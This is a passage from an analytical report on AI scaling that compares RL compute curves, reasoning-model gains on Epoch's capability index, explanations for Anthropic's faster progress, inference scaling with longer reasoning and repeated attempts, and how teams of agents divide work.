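$C$ is RL compute, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their best training recipe, ScaleRL, $B$ was about 2. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the model's total gain takes about nine times the compute. At ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$, the model has made 99% of the gain, and further RL on the same fixed set of problems adds almost nothing. Pretraining gains come more slowly but last longer. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the removable loss, and each further tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left.

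Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results as training continued to 100,000. Their forecast for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, also held when they extended it from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

Different methods levelled off at different ceilings. In one test, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to that mismatch. Allowing longer attempts slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. Many other popular techniques changed only how fast the model reached its ceiling. Some methods that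 looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so small experiments can easily lead a developer to choose the wrong method.

Model size mattered a great deal. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute, and had a much higher ceiling. This suggests that RL makes pretraining more valuable instead of replacing it. However, the comparison involves only two models, which also differ in design. Khatri and colleagues leave a law that combines pretraining compute, model size and RL compute to future work.

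Their formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and their problems were mostly in mathematics. Frontier developers keep adding new problems and better base models, so the overall trend may consist of many S-curves, each starting before the last has flattened. A high pass rate on familiar kinds of problems doesn't guarantee broader ability. In runs with small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising.

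*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of percentage points:

$$R(C) = R_0 + k \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Both laws fitted the measured range almost perfectly. In mathematics, their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the measured compute. They were less reliable in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Most runs outside the big companies stop long before any ceiling appears.

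A forecast that proves accurate at twice the compute could have come from either law. Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and has reached the midpoint, 40%, with $B = 2$. Doubling the compute brings it to 52% on the S-curve and to 54% on a straight line with the same slope at the midpoint. That difference is no larger than the 2-point margin of error Khatri and colleagues found for the ceiling when they repeated a run. With ten times the compute, the S-curve gives just under 60% and the line gives 86%.

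### How much RL compute buys

Ord thinks extra RL compute improves models little. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each chart covered roughly a hundredfold range. A hundred times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The RL line was only half as steep, so a hundred times the RL compute raised the score by about 30 points, and a gain of 60 points would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

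Part of the difference may come from attempts getting longer during training. If their length grows as the $k$-th power of the number of training steps $t$, total compute grows as

$$C \propto t^{\,k+1}$$

With $k = 1$, ten times as many steps take 100 times the compute. A score that rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps therefore rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute, which is the factor Ord found. Readers of Ord's essay suggested this mechanism and proposed limiting the length of attempts to counter it. But Khatri and colleagues found that longer attempts raise the ceiling, so the extra compute has some benefit.

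The comparison is also between compute a developer uses once, in training, and compute used every time the model runs. Every later user benefits from the improvement RL makes, so RL can still be worthwhile even if the gain per FLOP is small.

Nesov replies to Ord that if RL scales more slowly than pretraining and developers use similar amounts of compute for both, then in the long run RL simply fails to make overall progress faster than pretraining alone would. Giving half of all training compute to RL would halve pretraining compute once, without changing its growth rate. On this view, Ord's calculation gives reason to expect progress to return to its earlier pace, not to collapse.

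RL compute could grow very fast at first because it started small. If RL uses 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5. After that, RL compute can grow only slightly faster than the total. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Nesov thought that RL compute had nearly caught up with pretraining at Grok 4. If so, the period when RL could grow tenfold without adding much to total compute ended in mid-2025.

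Nesov thinks RL can matter without improving general ability, because it can develop particular skills. Enough of these skills might let AI systems prepare training problems for new jobs on their own. Developers could then keep adding S-curves without much human work.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are the usual example of what RL can add. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, answers directly, while o3, released in April 2025, reasons at length first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that their pretraining losses were about the same but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to RL. The 127 matches GPT-4o's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, so both scores probably come from that index.

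Epoch AI's own table lists scores of 128.8 and 147.1, a gap of 18 points instead of 22. The 90% intervals, 124 to 131 and 145 to 149, do not overlap, so the gain is real whichever figure is used. Epoch AI roughly equates every five points with a doubling of the time horizon, so 18 points correspond to a time horizon about twelve times as long. GPT-4.5, which relied on much more pretraining, scored only 137.6.

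The gap still overstates what RL alone contributed. The two releases were eleven months apart, so OpenAI had time to improve its other training data and methods, and o3 also uses far more inference compute per answer. Other pairs in the same table isolate the effect of RL better.

| Earlier or non-reasoning model | Later or reasoning model | Time between releases | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
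| GPT-4o, 128.8 | o3, 147.1 | 11 months | 18.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 8 months | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | under 1 month | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 4 days | 5.7 |

The two Claude models had identical pretraining losses on Anthropic's chart, and the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs each share a base model. The gains are smaller for pairs released closer together. Turning a model into a reasoning model added about six or seven points in the closest pairs, and the rest of the 18 points came from another year of work, including more RL. The Qwen comparison probably understates the effect of RL, since developers also use some RL on models that answer directly.

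o1 scored 142.7 on ECI, about 14 points above GPT-4o. o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1 but scored only 4.4 points higher. That looks like diminishing returns, although ECI combines many subjects and RL mostly helps with only some of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, writes that OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o and that the largest gains were in areas where a program can check the answer.

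RL was nevertheless a good use of money at the time. In a September 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's unusually small training budget to OpenAI's decision to scale up the later training stages of a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, very likely with less total training compute.

### When the trends bent

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score across the industry rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It later estimated the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others.

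Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. After revising its tasks in early 2026, it found a doubling time of about four months for models released since 2024 and about three months for those released in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimated a smaller speed-up of 40% from October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. These estimates depend heavily on when the analyst assumes the trend changed.

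RL cannot account for the whole change if April 2024 is the right date, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. Models that answer directly had also begun improving faster. The best of them gained less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and almost 9 in the next nine and a half months, up to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the exact earlier pace is uncertain too, but the later gain is substantial. Better training data and larger models probably contributed.

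Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a single jump and then improved two to three times faster. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and the three measures emphasize mathematics and programming, where RL works best. RL, longer reasoning and greater inference compute also arrived within a few months of each other, so the dates alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

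### Anthropic's later acceleration

A second dispute is about why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI help with research was responsible. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

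The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The 80% estimate is even harder to check. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

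The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts: Anthropic may have scaled up RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

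If AI help were the main cause, OpenAI would probably have sped up a second time too, because its researchers also use coding agents. Epoch AI's table shows no sign of that up to spring 2026.

| Company | Models compared | Gain in ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 21.2 | 17 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 11.7 | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 20.4 | 13 |
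| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 15.6 | 22 |

This supports nostalgebraist, but the RL explanation also has a gap. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and the company's best score rose by only 5 points in the next seven months. The explanation works only if Anthropic waited until late 2025 to use RL on a very large scale. That is possible, but Anthropic has not published the figures that would confirm it.

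Larger and better base models may also explain the faster progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted the data well. The speed-up in Anthropic's own figures depends heavily on that family too. The later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one if the break is put at Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times if it is put at Opus 4.6, the last Opus model before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview was almost six points above it. Anthropic's pretraining loss was also falling faster by then, which RL does not explain.

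METR and nostalgebraist disagree less about late 2025 than about what followed, because METR also gives AI help the smaller role at first. Some mixture of RL and better base models seems the most likely cause in late 2025. AI help may well have become important during 2026, but the public evidence does not support a figure as high as 80%.

### A faster rate or a single step

A temporary speed-up would leave models permanently ahead of the old trend. If time horizons doubled every four months for a year and then every seven months again, models would stay about nine months ahead. Nesov similarly expected RL to leave a one-time gain of less than a year once RL compute could no longer grow faster than total compute.

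So far the gain has lasted longer than that. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in December 2025, 24 points above GPT-4o, while thezvi puts GPT-5.2's pretraining loss at about GPT-4's level. On that estimate, OpenAI kept up a rapid pace for 19 months with almost no improvement in text prediction. The highest score among reasoning models also rose about 15 points a year before and after GPT-5. A single jump in September 2024 cannot produce that pattern, though a long catch-up period could.

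Results from 2026 are a poor test of whether RL's contribution is fading, because pretraining improved at the same time and may have hidden the decline. A better test would compare ECI scores across successive models with the same pretraining loss, which is possible now that the two companies have published loss figures. If the score at a fixed loss stops rising once RL takes a stable share of training compute, the gain from RL was a one-time increase. If it keeps rising, developers are still finding new problems and methods that raise the limit on what RL can add.

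The most direct evidence would be a chart of scores against RL compute for two training runs of the same frontier base model, one with a fixed set of problems and one with new problems added regularly. For Anthropic, it might be enough to know the year when RL first took a large share of its training compute. If that was 2024, nostalgebraist's explanation fails. If it was late 2025, the case for AI help has to be based on what happened afterwards.

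## Longer reasoning and repeated attempts by one model

Some gains from reinforcement learning appear only when a model writes long chains of reasoning, which use inference compute every time someone runs the model. A single model can use extra inference compute serially, by working for longer before answering, or in parallel, by making several separate attempts. Either way, scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time the compute doubles, up to a limit that depends on the model and the task. Extra inference compute can replace some training compute, but how much depends largely on whether there is a way to check the answers.

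### Longer reasoning

A model does about $2N$ FLOP per token, however hard the question is. Writing out its reasoning lets it do more computation on a hard question, and each step can use earlier results or correct earlier mistakes.

In OpenAI's chart, o1's AIME score rose steadily with the logarithm of inference compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same pattern on cybersecurity tasks, where each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Large gains therefore take far more compute. For example, if using ten times the tokens adds 10 points, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times the tokens.

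When a model's benchmark score rises by a similar amount with each doubling of the token budget, that pattern reflects the choice of tasks as well as the model's ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compared the time a person takes on each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to finish it. Tokens grew as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed five to ten times as many. If a benchmark has similar numbers of one-hour, two-hour, four-hour and eight-hour tasks, each doubling of the budget therefore brings a similar number of new tasks within reach.

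As a model reasons for longer, its accuracy eventually stops rising and can fall. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy started at 28.2% and 24.8%, peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped published results by release date and found that scores generally peak at higher token counts for newer models, although returns diminished in every period.

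McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits much further in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could summarise earlier work when their context filled up and could submit answers repeatedly. The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in tokens, so that gains can be compared across benchmarks.

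| Benchmark | Usual limit and tested limit, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
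| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench performance seems unresponsive to extra tokens only because the token limit hardly rose, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only twelve problems. On HealthBench, the models had no tools and little to check their answers against, and more tokens can't supply a medical fact that a model never learned. The grading or test set-up may also have hidden some improvement on HealthBench.

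Longer work can also fail when it starts from a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents assigned to improve another model through further training. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved one more problem when the agents used about 14 million more tokens, a difference within the noise. The agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one.

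Token limits also affect how fast AI seems to improve. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while reductions in token use are less consistent. Ruiloba Portilla found no steady change in how much each extra token improves performance, but mostly used question-and-answer benchmarks, which leave less room for long work.

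### Repeated attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At $p = 0.02$, the chance of at least one right answer is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one right answer in $k$ attempts "coverage", or pass@$k$.

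The research on these curves largely goes back to two papers from the summer of 2024. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the best way to use a fixed amount of inference compute on a problem depended on how hard the problem was. Adjusting the method to the difficulty was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N, which generates many answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest.

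The formula applies to a single problem, and using a benchmark's average success rate in it overestimates coverage. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, one the model solves half the time and one it never solves. The average success rate is 25%, for which the formula predicts 94% coverage after ten attempts. Actual coverage is about 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above that. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by estimating how success rates vary between problems. This variation also produces the nearly straight lines. Making ten times as many attempts mainly adds problems with success rates about a tenth as high, so coverage rises steadily with each tenfold increase if the problems' success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

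Coverage can overstate a weak model's ability. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark with one attempt at each, and 57% with 10,000 attempts. Many of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since answers in such competitions are often small whole numbers. Guessing doesn't work for a long computer program, and no Pythia model, even with 12 billion parameters, solved any problems on the programming benchmark CodeContests in 10,000 attempts.

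### Picking the right answer

A right answer among 100 is useful only if someone or something can identify it. A proof checker can test every candidate, so higher coverage means more solved problems. A software test suite works nearly as well, but it can pass a program with an error it doesn't test for.

Without a verifier, the simplest method is majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. More attempts then make the result worse, because a vote over 1,000 attempts almost always picks the wrong answer, even though about 300 attempts are correct.

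Over a whole benchmark, voting therefore levels off at roughly the share of problems where the model's most common answer is right. Brown and colleagues saw this with Llama-3-8B on MATH. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best result from voting or a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

An imperfect verifier helps less as problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of attempts are right, about two-thirds of the accepted answers are right. If only 0.02% of attempts are right, about 2% of the accepted answers are. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model, where extra attempts beat extra training only if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough.

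### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared serial and parallel work with the same total number of tokens. The figures below are averages over the six models, and a set of ten runs counts as a success if any run succeeds.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten runs, each a tenth as long | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
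| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

Separate runs help most on the two benchmarks where the model simply answers a question. These two also lack an automatic verifier, so a user with ten candidate answers might not know which to keep and may miss much of the gain. The same problem arises within a single run, where a model may submit a right answer and later replace it with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer of a run lowered scores on most benchmarks. In a small trial, having a model choose among the submitted answers recovered much of that loss on some benchmarks.

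On the other three, the model works step by step with tools, and splitting the budget between runs helps only once each run is long enough to finish. To see why continuing a run matters, suppose a job has ten steps and each try at a step works half the time. An agent that can check each step and repeat it needs about 20 tries in all, while one that starts over after any failure succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts.

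On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did better with one long run than with ten short ones. This is weak evidence, with only six models and twelve problems, but the results of longer experiments are consistent with it.

### A day on one task

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, tested runs of at least 12 hours in *EdgeBench* (July 2026). The 134 tasks include machine-checked proofs, large software projects and games, and take human experts 57 hours on average. Five models each worked on every task three times. They could test their work locally and submit it to a separate judge, which returned feedback from hidden tests or grading criteria.

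ByteDance calls the improvement during a run "learning", but the model's parameters don't change. The agent improves because it keeps its files, its earlier results and the judge's feedback. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far followed an S-curve like the one for RL, with working time $t$ in place of RL compute:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and $\beta$ the steepness. ByteDance derives the curve by treating a task as many small parts, in which finished parts help the agent with unfinished ones. If $x$ is the finished share, progress depends both on how much there is to build on and on how much is left:

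$$\frac{dx}{d \log t} = \beta x (1-x)$$

The logarithm of time comes from a further assumption that each equal step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed. ByteDance expects the law to fail on tasks with strong bottlenecks, such as those where success depends on one insight.

The fit is very close ($R^2 = 0.998$), but this is weaker support for the theory than it seems. The best score so far can only rise, and averaging 134 tasks smooths out the jumps, so many smooth curves would fit. Three other S-shaped formulas had typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for ByteDance's formula. A straight line in the logarithm of time had a clearly larger error of 0.72 points, so returns were changing within the period tested. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours but only 3.2 between the sixth and twelfth.

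ByteDance also tested two ways of using 12 hours per task with Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six two-hour runs that each started from scratch scored 36.1. The continuous run did better even though only the best short run counted, so it must have gained something from its accumulated experience. Most individual steps still brought little or no improvement. In one 12-hour run to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal, only 27 of 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points.

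Newer models also improve faster during a run. On 18 tasks where all models began with similar scores, the gain over two hours rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In ByteDance's fitted trend, this gain doubles about every three months. The doubling is between successive models, and an agent left running for three months would not speed up in this way. Chen (2026), in *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, reported this instead as agents doubling their learning speed by interacting with their environments. The trend must eventually end, because a model that starts near 7 on a 100-point scale can gain at most 93 points.

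### Exchanging training for inference

Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) estimated that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using somewhat more than 10 times the inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla gives the range from that study as 10 to 100 times. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay for Forethought, Ord writes that ten times the inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. Ord relies partly on the Epoch AI study, so the two estimates are not independent.

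Ruiloba Portilla's newer data give a similar figure. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in inference compute is smaller. If both groups had the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, the models trained with less compute would be about 3.2 times smaller, so generating 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the FLOP. The comparison is rough, since models with more training compute also tend to be newer and use better methods.

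The exchange saves compute only if people want few enough answers. Suppose the larger model uses $10^{15}$ FLOP per answer and the smaller one uses 4.5 times as much. Training the smaller model takes $9 \times 10^{24}$ fewer FLOP, but each answer takes $3.5 \times 10^{15}$ more, which cancels the saving after about 2.6 billion answers. A popular chatbot would soon reach that number, but a research group working on one hard problem would never need that many.

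A developer who expects to make many attempts at each problem can plan for this before training. Roberts and colleagues choose the number of parameters $N$, training tokens $D$ and attempts $k$ together, with one limit on training compute and another on inference compute per token:

$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

A smaller model gets more attempts from the same inference budget. A budget of 140 billion FLOP per token allows one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters or ten by a model with 7 billion. From 106 small models, Roberts and colleagues concluded that the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained such models, which beat Chinchilla-style ones under the same inference budgets. However, all their models had fewer than a billion parameters. The calculation also counts a problem as solved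 if any attempt is right, so it applies only where something can pick out the right answer.

Inference methods have made up for the largest differences in model size on short mathematics problems. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on the MATH-500 benchmark, with the best inference method for each model. Snell and colleagues found that a small model could beat one 14 times larger at equal compute, but only on problems where the small model already had some success. Brown and colleagues found that, at equal inference compute, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters always had higher coverage than one with 70 billion on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

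The formula gives zero for any number of attempts when $p = 0$. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 reasoning models and concluded that extra inference compute doesn't help once a problem is too hard for a model. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, trading training compute for inference compute usually works only over a few orders of magnitude.

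On EdgeBench, running longer made up for using a weaker model in one case but not in another. GPT-5.4 took 12 hours to reach 39.3, about what Opus 4.8 scored in two hours. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had reached only 31.0 after 12 hours and had gained 0.1 points in the last two hours, so it would probably never have matched Opus 4.8's two-hour score, even with more time.

Extra inference can also help a better model more. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On an easier benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Inference therefore seems to substitute for training best on easier tasks, while on harder tasks it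 helps more if the model has had more training.

These rates also matter for regulation. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A model just below that threshold could match one above it on some tasks by using more inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that such thresholds remain useful, because the gains from inference level off for any given amount of training.

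### Who pays for longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord argues that most of the recent gains came from using more inference compute. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. Anthropic's loss chart later supported that assumption, since its Sonnet models of the period had identical pretraining losses. Ord credited RL with the reasoning model's improvement when both models used the same number of tokens, and credited longer reasoning with the rest.

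| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in points | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens. A company can spread the one-time cost of training across its customers, but it pays for those tokens with every answer.

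The percentages depend on whether RL or longer reasoning is counted first, just as they do for methods that help only at scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use 30 times as many tokens productively because RL had taught it to. Without RL, the older model might have gained little from the extra tokens, in which case nearly all of the improvement required RL. Ord acknowledges that RL makes the longer reasoning possible, so his figures are best read as measuring how much of the gain requires extra compute each time the model is used.

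Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of a given ability soon falls. To reach 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. MIT's *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5 to 10 times a year. Ruiloba Portilla estimates 73 times a year for a combined index, but the estimate varies widely with the choice of data. If the cost fell tenfold a year, a $50,000 job would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that the cheaper models behind these figures may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

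Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that higher spending per job is a problem only if the cost of AI grows faster than the cost of the human work it replaces. If one model uses $10 of tokens on a job that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor uses $100 on a job that would cost $1,000, spending per job has risen tenfold but AI still costs a tenth as much as a person. AISI's measurements offer some support, since the tokens an agent needs grew no faster than the time a person needs. But AISI counted only the cheapest successful run on each task, so typical costs may grow faster. A reader of the Redwood post suggested checking directly whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons.

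Both replies do more to weaken Ord's conclusion that the costs will persist than his account of where the gains came from. They also concern the cost of a single job, while total spending can keep rising if cheaper tokens lead people to give AI longer jobs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 analysis in which demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

### Turning answers into training data

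Developers can also use extra compute once to train a model that needs fewer attempts at each later problem. They let a model make many attempts at a problem, keep the answers that a verifier accepts, and train the same model or a smaller one on them. If training raised the success rate on a type of problem from 2% to 20%, nine attempts would give the same 87% chance of at least one right answer as 100 attempts did before. The developer can then repeat the process on harder problems. Ruiloba Portilla, following Ord, compares this loop to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that searched for good moves and then trained on the results of its search.

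As with filtered synthetic text, each useful token takes more compute when fewer attempts succeed. At a success rate of 2%, producing a useful token takes about 17 times as much compute as training on it once. This can still be worthwhile, because the developer only has to produce the token once. At a success rate of one in a million, the factor is about 330,000. A problem the model never solves provides no training data.

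The loop also depends on the verifier. If developers keep the most common answer instead of a checked one, they train the model to repeat its most frequent mistakes with more confidence. The process should work best in programming and formal mathematics, where answers can be checked. Ruiloba Portilla points out that falling inference costs and smaller models make this training data cheaper to produce, but that public data do not show whether laboratories already run the full loop.

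## How teams of agents divide work and when they beat one agent

A team of agents divides a problem and exchanges results along the way, whereas separate attempts by one model share nothing until someone picks the best. Teams do well when a task splits into nearly independent parts, especially if it involves more material than fits in one agent's context window. They often do worse than one agent when each step depends on the one before. Many of the published gains are hard to interpret because the team also used several times more compute than the single agent.

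### One task through a team

In one test, Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer, but a team of agents found it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) explains how such a team works.

A lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context (the text it can process at once), because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and clear limits. For the board-member question, each might get a few companies. The subagents search the web in parallel, each in its own context, and send back only their findings. The lead agent merges these, looks for gaps and creates more subagents if needed. Finally,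 another agent matches the statements in the answer to their sources.

*SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a team in which a single orchestrator plans the work, creates subagents during the run and merges their reports. The subagents can have different roles, tools and underlying models. Other teams have a fixed set of members or no leader.

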